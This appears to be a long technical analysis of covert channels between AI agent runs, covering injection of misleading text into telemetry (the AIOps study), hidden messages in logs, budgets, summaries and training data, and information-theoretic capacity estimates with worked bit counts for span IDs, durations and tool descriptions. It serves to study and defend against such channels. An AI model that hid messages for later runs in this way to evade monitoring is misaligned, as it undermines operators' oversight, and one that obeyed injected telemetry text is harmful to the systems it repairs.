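Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, tested whether an outsider could use the telemetry to mislead such an agent into choosing a repair that would weaken the system's security. The outsider had no special access and could only use the application's public interface. This was enough to get misleading text into the records, because applications often log part of what visitors send them.

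Pasquini and colleagues tested the attack on three test applications, with two agent designs and two models. In 180 trials, it succeeded 90% of the time on average. On one application, a hotel-booking service, the outsider could influence only the web addresses recorded in traces, which badly distorted the text. The attack still worked in 82% of those trials. A separate model judged the results, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked 20 of its judgments by hand.

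The agents didn't obey everything they read. When the researchers planted ten stock attack phrases instead, every attempt failed, and in just over half of them the agent recognised the text as malicious. The study's main attack worked 96% of the time on GPT-4o but 84% on the newer GPT-4.1. Both models are old by now, so current models may well resist it better.

The study shows that text in a log can change what an agent does later, even when the writer controls only a small and awkward part of the record. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore describes telemetry as "an observation channel that an adversary can write to". An earlier agent run can write to it too, often more easily than a website visitor can, since it may write whole tool arguments. However, the attacker in the study was a person writing in ordinary language, which the reader did not have to decode.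 The results are therefore good evidence about free-text fields but very limited evidence about token counts or durations.

Pasquini and colleagues' defence has the same limit. Before the agent starts work, their software sends recognisable test strings through the public interface and checks where they appear in the telemetry. It then replaces whatever appears in those places with neutral labels, such as "User#12", before the agent sees it. None of the attacks worked against this defence, and the agents diagnosed faults about as well as before, because they rarely need to know what a visitor typed.

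If the writer were another agent, the same defence would leave gaps. It treats fields that visitors can't reach as trusted, and these may include the tool arguments and descriptions that agents write. It leaves timestamps unchanged. It also gives a repeated value the same label across runs, so a later run could see that two entries had matched. An operator could mark the agents' own text as untrusted, which would stop one run from leaving sentences for another, but the later run could still read the numbers.

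### Summaries, training data and budgets

An operator might have each run write a summary for the next one. The operator has permitted this channel, but if the summary includes lines like "the last run took 42 minutes and called the test tool nine times", it also gives the next run metadata at the start, without the run having to search for it.

How much detail survives depends on what writes the summary. Ordinary software copies the figures exactly as the runtime recorded them, while a model might round them or leave them out. For signals hidden in the wording, Salem and colleagues found that having a model rewrite the text erased their simplest hidden marks, but a subtler scheme mostly survived. GPT-5.2 wrote that subtler scheme correctly in only 18% of attempts.

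Training on old transcripts is a much slower way for a model to pick up a signal. A new model trained on records of what earlier models did has, in a sense, read them. Suitable records are easy to find. Panfilov and colleagues found thousands of agent sessions already online, and *OpsLLM* (2026), a paper on building a language model for software operations, cites a public dataset of agents' runs on IT tasks, though the citation doesn't show that anyone has trained a model on those runs.

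Salem and colleagues discuss whether a model could use this path to influence its successors. The model would need a tendency to leave messages for them, and the messages would have to affect a model that trained on them. On the second point, they cite an experiment in which one model generated sequences of numbers and another model picked up the first one's favourite animal by training on those numbers. They also imagine a future in which so much text contains hidden encodings that new models learn the technique from their training data, though they call this highly speculative.

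Training is still not a good way to send a token count. It mostly picks up patterns that recur across many examples, so a single number from a single run would almost certainly have no noticeable effect. Developers who prepare transcripts for training may also keep the messages and drop the durations and charges. A habit that appeared in thousands of runs would be more likely to reach the next model.

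A shared budget is faster but gives the reader less detail. Suppose a runtime shows each new run that $488 of the month's $500 remains. The new run can work out that earlier runs spent $12, but not how many runs there were or what each cost. It could calculate the latest run's charge from the previous balance, but a run that starts without memory lacks that balance unless another record shows it. Without it, the new run can isolate a charge only if there has been just one earlier run. Other users of the same budget make the total even less informative.

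Quotas work similarly. If a provider limits the number of requests per minute, an agent that finds part of the allowance already used can tell that something outside its current run has sent requests. The signal lasts only until the quota resets.

### Dead drops and how long they last

Network security researchers have studied covert channels in which the sender and receiver never contact each other. In *Introducing Dead Drops to Network Steganography using ARP-Caches and SNMP-Walks*, Schmidbauer, Wendzel and colleagues (2019) borrowed the spies' term *dead drop* for one kind. The sender hides a message in a computer's ARP cache without the owner's knowledge. This cache is a table of the hardware addresses of other machines on the network. The receiver then retrieves the message using SNMP, a standard protocol for monitoring network equipment.

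With agents, the operator's log would take the place of the cache, and the observability tool that of SNMP. In both cases, the receiver relies on a monitoring system that somebody set up for good reasons.

*Hiding Data in a Switched Network* (Mileva and Tikvesanski, 2022) uses network switches, the devices that connect an organisation's computers, to carry a hidden message. In its scenario, the sender's department has a high security clearance and the receiver's has a lower one. The two never communicate directly, but their departments share switches. The receiver gets the message within five minutes of connecting to the network, and the sender can then restore the original settings.

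Messages in caches tend not to last. *Covert Ephemeral Communication in Named Data Networking* (2013) examines a proposed internet design in which routers keep copies of data that recently passed through them. A receiver can read one bit by requesting a piece of data and timing the reply, which shows whether the nearby router already had a copy. The bit disappears when the router discards the copy. Reading also destroys the bit, because the receiver's request makes the router store a copy if it didn't have one.

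Logs last much longer. *Knock, Knock, Log* (Lamshöft, Neubert and colleagues) examines hidden messages in syslog, a widely used standard for recording system events. A single machine may keep its logs for hours, days or weeks, depending on how much it records. Central servers that collect logs from many machines may keep them for months or years, and a factory may keep them for as long as it operates. GitHub's 180 days falls within this range. Reading a log entry doesn't normally erase it, so any number of later runs could read it.

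Because logs are kept for a long time, a reader has to find the right entry among many others. *DYST (Did You See That?)* (Wendzel, Schmidbauer and colleagues, 2022) describes a channel that also depends on finding the right entry, called a *history covert channel*. The sender waits until someone else's ordinary traffic happens to match the message, then sends a small signal that points to it. In the paper's local-network version, the receiver can discard traffic after a few seconds.

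A log would give both parties a much longer history to point to. But a pointer to one of 1,000 entries can distinguish at most 1,000 messages, or about ten bits of information, however long the entries are. The sender also still needs a way to deliver the pointer.

Collecting a message may expose the receiver. Lamshöft agreed with a questioner that unusual access to logs is a warning sign, because the receiving program has to fetch the message. This warning sign would be less useful against an operations agent, which routinely reads logs.

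The table below compares the read paths. The entries for summaries, training, budgets and human decisions are estimates for typical setups, and a particular runtime could differ.

| Read path | Who reads | How soon | Level of detail | Same model at both ends? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool for searching traces, such as Elastic's | Any agent whose access covers the records | Within minutes, and until the operator deletes them | Single spans, or totals if the server adds them up | Often; in Elastic's example it was even the same chat |
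| Fault-diagnosis assistant | An operations agent | At the next alert or scheduled check | The log lines, metrics and traces that it asks for | Only if the operator uses one model for both jobs |
| Summary for the next run | The next run | As soon as it starts | A few figures, exact or rounded | Usually |
| Training on transcripts | A later model | Probably months | Patterns that recur across many runs | No, though it may be a successor |
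| Visible budget | Any run that shares the budget | The next time it sees the balance | One total for all spending so far | Often, if one model does most of the work |
| Visible quota | Any run that shares the quota | At once, until the quota resets | How much of the allowance is left | Often, if one model does most of the work |
| Person who changes a setting | A person, and then the next run | Days or weeks | One decision | Possibly, but with a person in between |

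## How is the capacity of a covert channel estimated?

An analyst who finds a path from one run to another also needs to know how much information it can carry. The tools for estimating this come from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s to study how much a noisy communication link can transmit.

The older security literature uses "bandwidth" to mean capacity. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, objected because engineers use "bandwidth" for the range of frequencies in a signal, and capacity depends on both that range and the noise.

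### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Suppose that a sender can leave one of two symbols, A or B, in a record. *Entropy* measures, in bits, how uncertain the reader is before looking. If *X* is the symbol and *p*(*x*) is the probability of each possibility, the entropy is

H(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

If A and B are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. It falls to 0.47 bits if the sender uses A 90% of the time, because the reader can usually guess correctly, and to zero if the sender always uses A.

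Now suppose that each symbol has a 10% chance of turning into the other one before the reader sees it. *Mutual information* is the amount by which reading the record reduces the reader's uncertainty:

I(*X*;*Y*) = H(*X*) − H(*X*|*Y*),

where *Y* is what the reader sees and H(*X*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. With A and B equally likely, a reader who sees an A is 90% sure that the sender wrote an A, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Each symbol therefore carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. It might seem that the answer should be 0.9, since nine symbols in ten arrive intact, but the reader doesn't know which ones are wrong.

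Capacity is the highest mutual information the sender can achieve by changing how often it uses each symbol. In this example, using the symbols equally often is best, so the capacity is 0.53 bits per use of the channel. Shannon proved that a suitable code can make errors as rare as the sender likes at any rate below capacity, but not above it. Such a code may need very long messages, so capacity is a poor guide to whether a short secret could leak.

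*Covert Channel Capacity* (Millen, 1987) connects information theory to computer security through the example of a machine that stores a single bit, which any user can flip. One user sends a message by flipping the bit or leaving it alone, and another user reads it, but other people may flip it in between. If *q* is the probability that they flip it an even number of times, the capacity is 1 − H(*q*) bits per reading, where H(*q*) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities *q* and 1 − *q*. The capacity is one bit per reading if nobody else flips the bit, and falls to zero if they are equally likely to flip it an odd or even number of times.

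Millen also proved that if one user does not interfere with another, as Goguen and Meseguer define interference, and the first user's inputs are independent of everyone else's, then the mutual information between the two users is zero. The converse is false. In the flipping machine, the sender always interferes with the reader under this definition, but random flips by other users can leave the reader with no information about the sender's input.

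Other agents' spending could similarly hide a signal in a shared budget, but an operator can't rely on this because those agents may be idle at night. For the same reason, the National Computer Security Center tells analysts to assume that only the sender and receiver are using the system when estimating a channel's maximum rate.

### From bits per use to bits per second

If every symbol takes the same time, the analyst can divide the capacity per use by that time to get bits per second. If some symbols take longer than others, the sender can gain by using the quick ones more often. The capacity is then

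C = max I(*X*;*Y*) / E(*T*),

where E(*T*) is the mean transmission time and the maximum is over how often the sender uses each symbol.

Suppose a noiseless channel has two symbols, one lasting 1 second and the other 2 seconds. A sender who uses them equally often transmits 1 bit every 1.5 seconds on average, or 0.667 bits per second. A sender who uses the short one 62% of the time transmits 0.96 bits per symbol, but the average symbol takes 1.38 seconds, so the rate rises to 0.694 bits per second, which is the channel's capacity.

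We can find it without trying out different frequencies by counting messages. Let N(*t*) be the number of different messages that last exactly *t* seconds. Each one starts with either the short symbol or the long one, so

N(*t*) = N(*t* − 1) + N(*t* − 2).

This is the rule for the Fibonacci numbers. For long messages N(*t*) grows like *x*^*t* for some number *x*, and substituting this into the rule gives

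1/*x* + 1/*x*² = 1.

The positive solution is the golden ratio, (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618. Choosing one of *x*^*t* messages conveys *t* log₂ *x* bits in *t* seconds, so the capacity is log₂ 1.618 ≈ 0.694 bits per second.

Channels like this occur in real computers. *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel* (Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang, 1996) describes a process that times its own jobs on a shared processor. A job takes one unit of time if the processor is otherwise free and two if another process has also submitted one, so the other process can send a message by choosing when to submit jobs.

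### Two methods and two channels

The time needed to send a symbol sometimes also depends on the previous symbol. For example, in the Unix directory channel, where the receiver tries to delete a directory, a sender who wants the directory empty does nothing if it is already empty.

Millen's finite-state method, which he published in 1989, can handle this. The analyst defines a state for each condition of the shared resource, such as "empty" and "not empty", and works out the time T*ij* for a complete exchange that starts in state *i* and ends in state *j*. This includes the sender's action, the receiver's reading, any resetting, and two switches of the processor between the programs. If N*i*(*t*) is the number of messages of length *t* that start in state *i*, then

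N*i*(*t*) = Σ*j* N*j*(*t* − T*ij*).

This is the Fibonacci rule again, with one equation for each state. With two states, 0 and 1, substituting exponential growth gives

(1 − *x*^(−T₀₀)) (1 − *x*^(−T₁₁)) = *x*^(−T₀₁ − T₁₀),

and the capacity is log₂ of the largest solution.

Tsai and Gligor published a simpler formula in 1988:

B = *b* / (T*r* + T*s* + 2T*cs*).

Here *b* is the number of bits per exchange, usually 1. T*s* is the average time to set the shared value, T*r* is the average time to read it and reset everything, and T*cs* is the time to switch the processor from one program to the other. The formula divides *b* by the average length of an exchange. It assumes that the sender uses equal numbers of 0s and 1s.

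The National Computer Security Center applied both methods to two channels in Secure Xenix, a hardened version of Unix, running on an IBM PS/2 computer. One was the directory channel, and the other used the inode table, where Unix tracks the files in use. The sender fills the table or frees a place in it, and the receiver can tell which by trying to open a file.

| Channel | Lengths of the four exchanges (ms) | Average (ms) | Tsai–Gligor (bits/s) | Millen's method, as printed (bits/s) | Millen's method, recalculated (bits/s) |
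|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inode table | 18, 18.2, 18.4, 30 | 21.15 | 47.28 | 47.63 | 47.63 |
| Directory | 446, 468, 3,026, 3,056 | 1,749 | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.744 |

The printed figure of 0.512 must be wrong. A sender who uses 0s and 1s equally often can achieve the Tsai–Gligor rate of 0.572 on a noiseless channel, so the maximum can't be lower than that. Solving Millen's equation with the Center's timings gives 0.744 bits per second. The mistake may have come from using natural logarithms instead of base 2, which would give 0.516.

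The corrected figure also fits the Center's explanation of when the methods differ. Their results are similar when a 0 and a 1 take about the same time, and in the Center's experience they differed by at most 20% in such cases. Millen's method gives a higher rate when the times are very different. In the directory channel, a 1 takes about three seconds because the failed attempt to delete the directory is slow, while a 0 takes less than half a second. In the best code, about 79% of the symbols are 0s, and the rate is 30% higher than the simple formula gives.

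This matters most after someone has tried to slow a channel down. A common defence is to delay only the error message that the receiver relies on, which makes one symbol much slower than the other. The simple formula would then overstate how well the delay works.

Both methods also depend on timing the right operation. *Estimating and Measuring Covert Channel Bandwidth in Multilevel Secure Operating Systems* (Shieh, 1999) lists a Xenix operation that takes 0.4 milliseconds to expand a file but 420 milliseconds to shrink one. Only shrinking changes the number of free disk blocks, so an analyst estimating a channel based on free blocks would be wrong to use the faster time. Someone analysing an agent could make the same mistake by timing its fastest tool call, if the agent can only vary how long slower calls take.

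### Counters and overlapping fields

A token count can take thousands of values, so it doesn't fit a two-state diagram well. Shieh pointed out the same problem with operating-system counters, such as the one Unix uses to number new processes. The sender can convey several bits at once by raising the counter further, but larger increases take longer, so at some point adding more bits slows the channel down.

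Suppose that the fixed part of each exchange takes 500 times as long as raising the counter by one. Shieh's formula then gives 7 bits per exchange as the best choice, which is about 5.6 times as fast as sending one bit at a time. A somewhat higher rate is possible because the formula assumes that every message takes as long as the largest one. If we treat every possible increase as a separate symbol and solve the same kind of equation as for the 1-second and 2-second symbols, the capacity is about 6.8 times the one-bit rate. The capacity is finite even if the counter has no upper limit, since very large counts take too long to be worth using.

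An agent can also change several fields at once. Shieh showed that the total capacity of channels used together can't exceed the sum of their separate capacities, but it can be much lower. For example, a Unix operation may make three checks in turn and stop at the first failure, so the receiver learns only which check failed or that none did. These four possible outcomes give 2 bits, while three independent yes-or-no values would give 3 bits. In general, *N* such checks give log₂(*N* + 1) bits.

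Fields in agent records overlap in a similar way. Token count, response time and data size all rise with hidden reasoning, so adding up their capacities would count much of the same information three times. The sum is still a safe upper bound, but it may be too high to be very useful.

### Noise that affects only one symbol

In the shared-processor channel, noise comes from ordinary users. If one of them submits a job while the sender is staying idle to send a short symbol, the receiver sees a delay of two units instead of one. Ordinary users can therefore make a short symbol look long, but not the reverse. Moskowitz and colleagues call this a *timed Z-channel*.

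Let the symbols last *t*₁ and *t*₂ seconds, let *p* be the probability that a short symbol arrives intact, and let *q* = 1 − *p*. Moskowitz and colleagues proved that the capacity is log₂ *x*, where *x* is the positive solution of

*x*^(−*t*₂) + *p* *q*^(*q*/*p*) *x*^(−*t*₁) = 1.

Without noise, the extra factor equals 1, and for symbols of 1 and 2 seconds the equation becomes the one for the golden ratio. If noise lengthens one short symbol in ten, the factor is about 0.70 and the capacity falls from 0.69 to 0.49 bits per second. If noise lengthens half of them, the capacity is still 0.18 bits per second, so occasional delays from other users slow a channel like this but don't reduce its capacity to zero.

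The formula covers only two symbols. Moskowitz and colleagues found noisy channels harder to analyze with more symbols, although earlier work on noiseless timing channels had shown that extra symbols can greatly increase capacity. A logged duration can take many values, so a two-symbol estimate could be far too low.

### Queues and tool calls

Delays in a real system often come from waiting in a queue. In the standard model, the sender encodes a message in the times at which it submits jobs, a server handles the jobs one at a time, and the receiver sees only when each job finishes. The server distorts the timing because some jobs take longer than others and delay those behind them.

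Anantharam and Verdú (1996), in *Bits through queues*, found the capacity when service times follow an exponential distribution, which means that the time a job still needs has nothing to do with how long it has already taken. If the server completes an average of μ jobs per second while it is busy, the capacity is

C = μ/e nats per second.

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits, so the capacity is about 0.53μ bits per second. A tool that takes an average of two seconds per job would carry about 0.27 bits per second.

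If the sender submits an average of λ jobs per second to a server that can process an average of μ, the channel can carry λ ln(μ/λ) nats per second, according to *Timing Capacity of Queues with Random Arrival*. More jobs give the sender more chances to signal, but they also cause more waiting, which makes the original timing harder to recover. Capacity is highest at λ = μ/e, when the server is busy about 37% of the time.

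Logs usually record time in small fixed units, and the result has a version for time divided into such units, or ticks. *Timing Channel* (2016) gives the capacity as H(λ) − (λ/μ)H(μ) bits per tick, where λ is now the probability that a job arrives in a given tick and μ is the probability that a busy server finishes its job in that tick. If μ is 0.5, the capacity is highest when λ is 0.2, at 0.32 bits per tick.

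Anantharam and Verdú showed that exponential service, which gives a capacity of μ/e, has the lowest capacity of any single-server queue with the same average service time. μ/e is therefore a minimum, not a safe upper limit. In *Robust decoding for timing channels*, Sundaresan and Verdú showed that a receiver designed for exponential service can still achieve μ/e with other servers, as long as the service times have stable statistics. If every job took exactly two seconds, a receiver with a perfect clock could work out when each one started, and the capacity would be unlimited. In practice, the precision of the clock would limit it.

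Tool calls resemble a queue in some respects. An agent has some control over when it calls a tool, the tool takes an unpredictable time to respond, and callers may have to wait if it is busy. Agents that use the same tool also share its capacity. *Capacity of Queues Via Point-Process Channels* (Sundaresan and Verdú, 2006) proves that two senders using one exponential server can't achieve a combined rate above μ/e, even if they cooperate.

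The differences matter more, though. A span records both when a call started and how long it took, so someone reading the log doesn't have to infer the start from the finish, which removes the timing uncertainty that limits the queue channel. An agent can also often influence the service time by giving the tool a larger or smaller task, whereas in the queue model the service time is pure noise. And an agent that waits for each result before making the next call never has its own calls queued.

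Some agents call several tools at once, which is closer to a queue with several servers. Sundaresan and Verdú found only bounds on the capacity of such a queue, and the capacity becomes infinite if the number of servers is unlimited. The queue result is therefore most useful for the narrower problem where one agent cannot read the log and sees only when a shared tool becomes free.

### Estimating mutual information from samples

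The calculations so far assume that the analyst knows how often noise changes a symbol. For an agent's token counts, an operator has to measure this. One way is to have a test agent send random bits, have a decoder try to recover them, and count how often each sent value led to each received value.

The simplest estimate, known as the *plug-in estimate*, puts the observed frequencies straight into the formula for mutual information:

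I(*X*;*Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*,*y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*,*y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))].

The capacity estimate tends to be too high in small samples. Even if the channel carries no information, the sent and received bits will match slightly more or less often than expected by chance. Deviations in either direction raise the estimate, because a decoder that is wrong more often than chance is as informative as one that is right more often.

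The Miller–Madow correction subtracts the approximate size of this bias, which is

(*r* − 1)(*c* − 1) / (2*N* ln 2) bits

for a table with *r* rows, *c* columns and *N* samples. Suppose that a test sends ten 0s and ten 1s, and the decoder gets six of each right. The plug-in estimate is 0.029 bits per symbol and the correction is 0.036. The result is slightly negative, and since mutual information can't be negative, the analyst reports zero. If the decoder had achieved the same 60% accuracy over 200 symbols, the correction would be only 0.004, leaving about 0.025 bits. The same accuracy is good evidence of a signal in the larger test but not in the smaller one.

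*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) uses this corrected estimate to test a monitor for agents' outgoing messages. Metere warns against the common shortcut of calculating 1 − H(*a*) from the decoder's accuracy *a*. Chance alone makes the result positive on average, as it does with the plug-in estimate.

The correction removes only the average bias. For a closed channel with two symbols, roughly a third of large tests would still give a small positive result after the correction. Reporting negative results as zero slightly raises the average again, because negative errors no longer cancel the positive ones. It would therefore be sensible to report a margin of error or repeat the test before drawing a conclusion from a very small result.

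Fields with many possible values require much more data. With ten possible values sent and ten received, the correction is still 0.12 bits after 500 runs. A token count may have thousands of possible values, so the analyst would have to group them, and grouping them too coarsely could hide a real signal.

### Why a measurement doesn't cover every code

Suppose a runtime rounds every duration to the nearest ten seconds. An operator tests a code that changes durations by about a second, finds that the decoder does no better than chance, and correctly reports zero mutual information for that code. The channel could still carry information, because a code that changed durations by twenty seconds would survive the rounding.

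Apart from sampling error, the mutual information measured between the sent and decoded messages cannot exceed the channel's capacity. The measurement therefore gives a lower bound on capacity, but a defender wants an upper bound. Metere reports zero residual capacity for many of the channels tested, but this result applies only to the encoders used in the test. Metere acknowledges that a sender who knew how the image filter worked could choose a code that the filter doesn't remove.

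A capacity calculation takes the maximum over all the ways of using a channel's symbols, so it covers every possible code, including codes that nobody has thought of. But it applies only to the channel as the analyst has described it, so it omits any code that uses a symbol missing from that description.

An operator could combine the two approaches. The test agent would aim for each value of a field many times, and the operator would record how often each value in the log differed from the intended one. From those error rates, the operator could calculate the capacity for all codes that use those values. This assumes that the test agent controls the field as well as any later agent will. A more capable model may be better at hitting a chosen token count, so the operator would need to repeat the measurement after changing models.

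### How well the assumptions fit agents

The first assumption is that the analyst knows all the symbols. This was reasonable for a directory that was either empty or not, but durations have no natural list of symbols. If the agent can use only durations of 1 and 2 seconds, the noiseless capacity is 0.69 bits per second. Allowing any whole number of seconds raises the capacity to 1 bit per second, and adding half-seconds, still with a minimum of 1 second, raises it to 1.39. A finer clock increases the capacity further until noise makes neighbouring values impossible to tell apart, so an estimate for agents depends heavily on the precision of the log. For free text, the only safe bound may be the maximum length of the field.

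Capacity in bits per second also assumes a channel that runs steadily for a long time. The Center notes that such calculations normally apply only to channels that can continue indefinitely, but warns that one that stops after a fixed amount of data may still leak a lot. An agent run usually leaves a limited number of records and then ends, so bits per run is probably a more useful unit than bits per second.

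The older formulas also include delays that don't apply to a log. On a single processor, the sender has to stop while the receiver reads each bit, so Tsai and Gligor included the reading time and two switches between programs. An agent can write a series of values to a log without waiting, and a later run can read them a month afterwards. Their formula would therefore underestimate the writing rate for a log.

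Millen's method ignores the work the two sides do to stay synchronised. The Center accepts this because nobody can predict what the two sides have privately agreed, and because ignoring the work keeps the estimate a maximum. Timestamps and sequence numbers put log entries in order, which may make synchronisation easier, but the reader still has to find the right run among many others and know which fields matter. Ignoring this work gives a valid upper bound, but it may be far above what two agents could achieve without a prior agreement.

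The last assumption, that the sender can choose any symbol at any time, also overstates the sender's freedom. Unlike a program planted only to leak data, an agent usually has a task to finish, and the task largely determines how many tools it calls and how much it writes. If the agent can use symbol B in only one run out of ten, even a noiseless two-symbol channel carries at most 0.47 bits per run instead of 1. An analyst can include a limit like this by taking the maximum only over the symbol frequencies that the task allows. The limit is hard to justify, though, because an agent may be able to do the same task in many different ways.

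## How much could one agent run leave in its metadata, and how much would matter?

Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls in two hours, and the runtime logs one span for each call. The table below gives upper bounds for three of the logged values. Everything in the second column is an assumption.

| Value | Assumption | Most it could hold | Average rate over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span IDs | The runtime generates them at random | 0 bits from the agent | 0 bits per second |
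| Span IDs | The agent can choose all 64 bits of each ID | 12,800 bits | 1.8 bits per second |
| Durations | The agent can give each call any of four durations, and a reader can always tell them apart | 400 bits | 0.056 bits per second |
| Daily charge | The agent controls the whole charge, and a reader can distinguish 1,000 amounts | About 10 bits | 0.0014 bits per second |

The first two rows describe the same field, and they differ only because of who sets it. If the agent could choose the IDs, it could store 200 × 64 bits, or 1,600 bytes, in them.

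A choice between four durations conveys at most 2 bits, so 200 calls convey at most 400. The run lasts 7,200 seconds, an average of 36 seconds per call, so the four durations could be several seconds apart. Using eight durations instead of four would raise the bound only to 600 bits, while doubling the number of calls would raise it to 800.

If the writer uses only letters and spaces, 400 bits can spell out about 84 characters, roughly one sentence. Free-text descriptions hold far more. The one Claude Code wrote in Holmwood's test was 42 characters long, and 200 descriptions of that length come to about 1,400 words, which a later run could read without decoding. An operator who keeps descriptions should probably address them before durations.

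### Why the real figure is usually lower

The 400-bit figure holds only if a reader never confuses two durations. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested how well an outsider can read such timing signals from web-browsing agents. Their web page offered an agent four references, one of which matched what it was privately working on, and assigned each a different range of delays between requests. They then tried to identify the agent's choice from the delays.

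A usable timing signal appeared in 87.3% of trials. When it did, the researchers identified the right reference 58.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Assuming that the four references were equally common and the errors fell evenly on the three wrong answers, each attempt carried

0.873 × (2 − 1.63) ≈ 0.32 bits

instead of 2. The 1.63 is the uncertainty that remains after reading the signal. Even errors would make 27.6% of the decoded bits wrong, close to the 26.1% that Liang and colleagues report, so the assumption seems reasonable. At this rate, 200 durations would carry about 64 bits.

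Durations in a runtime's own log might be cleaner, because the researchers measured delays across the internet and the agents weren't trying to communicate. Other kinds of signal did much better than timing. The researchers identified the right reference 93.8% of the time by looking at which link the agent opened, which is about 1.5 bits per attempt. Logs often record such choices too, in the tool arguments.

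The agent also has a task to finish, which limits how many durations it can choose. If it can choose the duration of only 50 of the 200 calls, the bound falls from 400 bits to 100, or to about 16 if there is as much noise as in the timing test. An agent that has to avoid attention can hide even less. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) draws on older work on information hiding to make the point that behaviour closer to normal is harder to detect but carries less hidden information.

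Many operators store only a sample of their traces. If an operator keeps one trace in ten, chosen at random, a run leaves 40 bits on average. But the operator keeps or drops each trace as a whole, so a run has a 10% chance of leaving all 400 bits and otherwise leaves nothing. An agent that repeated the same message in 22 runs would have a 90% chance of getting at least one copy into the log. These figures assume that the selection is random. If the operator keeps every trace that contains an error, for example, the agent can influence which traces survive.

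Storing totals lowers the bound much more reliably. If the four durations are evenly spaced and the operator keeps only the run's total tool time, the total can take just 601 values, which is about 9 bits. If the operator instead keeps a count of how many calls had each duration, but not their order, about 20 bits remain, so nearly all of the original 400 came from the order of the calls. Combining runs into one daily charge has a similar effect, since ten runs that share a charge have only 10 bits between them.

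### What timings and sizes reveal in practice

Studies of model services show how much these measurements can reveal even when nobody is trying to send a message, and some of the clearest evidence comes from prompt caches. Providers store part of the work they do on a prompt so they can process later prompts with the same beginning faster and more cheaply. A customer who gets an unusually quick response can infer that someone recently sent a prompt with that beginning. Each test reveals at most one bit, because the beginning is either cached or not.

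In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. For each test they collected 250 response times for prompts that should have been cached and 250 for random prompts, all 5,000 tokens long. They detected caching at eight providers, and at seven of these, one customer's prompt could speed up the response to another customer's.

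The difference was unmistakable with 250 measurements of each kind, but a single response time was less reliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect, one response time identified a cached prompt with a score of about 0.8 for most services, and no better than chance when prompts were very short. Gu and colleagues also couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token, which they would have needed to reconstruct someone's prompt token by token. At least five providers changed their systems after the researchers reported the problem.

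Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, ran similar tests on OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025. None of these providers shared a cache between customers who connected directly, but all three did when customers went through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests under its own account. Customers who used their own provider accounts through OpenRouter did not share a cache.

Fahey examined both response times and the cached-token counts that some providers report with each response. OpenAI's response times never showed caching at the study's strict statistical threshold, even within one account, but the reported count did. Through the gateway, Groq's count showed that every test prompt had hit another customer's cached text, while the response times again fell short of the threshold. An operator who estimated this channel from response times alone would badly underestimate it. OpenTelemetry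 recommends logging the cached-token count.

An observer on the network can't read encrypted traffic between customers and models but can see the packets' sizes and arrival times. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used these to pick out conversations about whether money laundering is legal from thousands on other subjects. On 17 of the 28 models they tested, their classifier scored above 98% on a measure where guessing would score around 50%. Packet sizes usually revealed more than timing. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, one type of classifier scored 98.3% from sizes alone and 75.4% from timing alone.

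Very detailed metadata can reveal some of the text itself. Weiss and colleagues reconstructed 27% of an assistant's responses from the lengths of individual tokens, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Agents also have recognisable traffic patterns, because they work in steps and their tools take different amounts of time. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that timing and volume were enough to distinguish agent behaviours. Its method, AgentPrint, identified which agent produced the traffic with an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 would mean no missed or false identifications.

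*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) measured, in bits, how much traffic metadata reveals about which of ten models wrote a response. Perfect identification would require log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The sizes of packet bursts revealed an estimated 3.02 bits, and the gaps between packets revealed 1.68. A classifier given only the total size of the response was right 23% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

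The result for total size is probably the closest to an ordinary log, which might store one duration and one token count for a whole model call. But an agent's log also contains an informative sequence of calls. Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded teams of agents working on ten kinds of task. From the traffic of one agent in a team, they identified the kind of task 66.5% or 78% of the time, depending on how the team was organised. If all ten kinds were equally common, this is at least 1.3 or 1.9 bits per team run.

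McDonald and Bar Or, like Pouryousef and colleagues, used classifiers that needed labelled examples to learn from and had only a few possible answers. None of the results from the cache and traffic studies is an upper bound for a covert channel, because the models produced their patterns by accident and a deliberate sender could pick values that are easy to tell apart.

### The US limits of the 1980s

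The US Department of Defense's criteria for evaluating secure computers, first published in 1983, include guidance on how much leakage is acceptable. One chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, describes a rate over 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It treats channels below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings, since removing them could slow the system too much. It also recommends that developers make it possible to audit any channel that can exceed 0.1 bits per second.

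The National Computer Security Center turned this into a fuller policy in 1993:

- Ignore channels below 0.1 bits per second.
- Eliminate channels above 0.1 bits per second wherever possible, and audit the use of any that remain.
- Reduce channels that can't be eliminated to 1 bit per second or less, whenever possible.

In the example run, span IDs that the agent could choose would exceed both limits. The policy would not cover the durations or the daily charge. But a channel running at exactly 0.1 bits per second would carry 720 bits in two hours, so a channel the policy does not cover can still carry several hundred bits per run.

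The Center admitted that the two values "are not justified based on any specific policy". They rested on a general judgement about performance and on the speed of old terminals. In its 1993 guide, the Center argues that nobody can choose the right limits while designing a system, because the danger depends on where people use it. The danger also depends on the channel, because noise may keep the actual rate far below the maximum and some channels are much easier to exploit than others.

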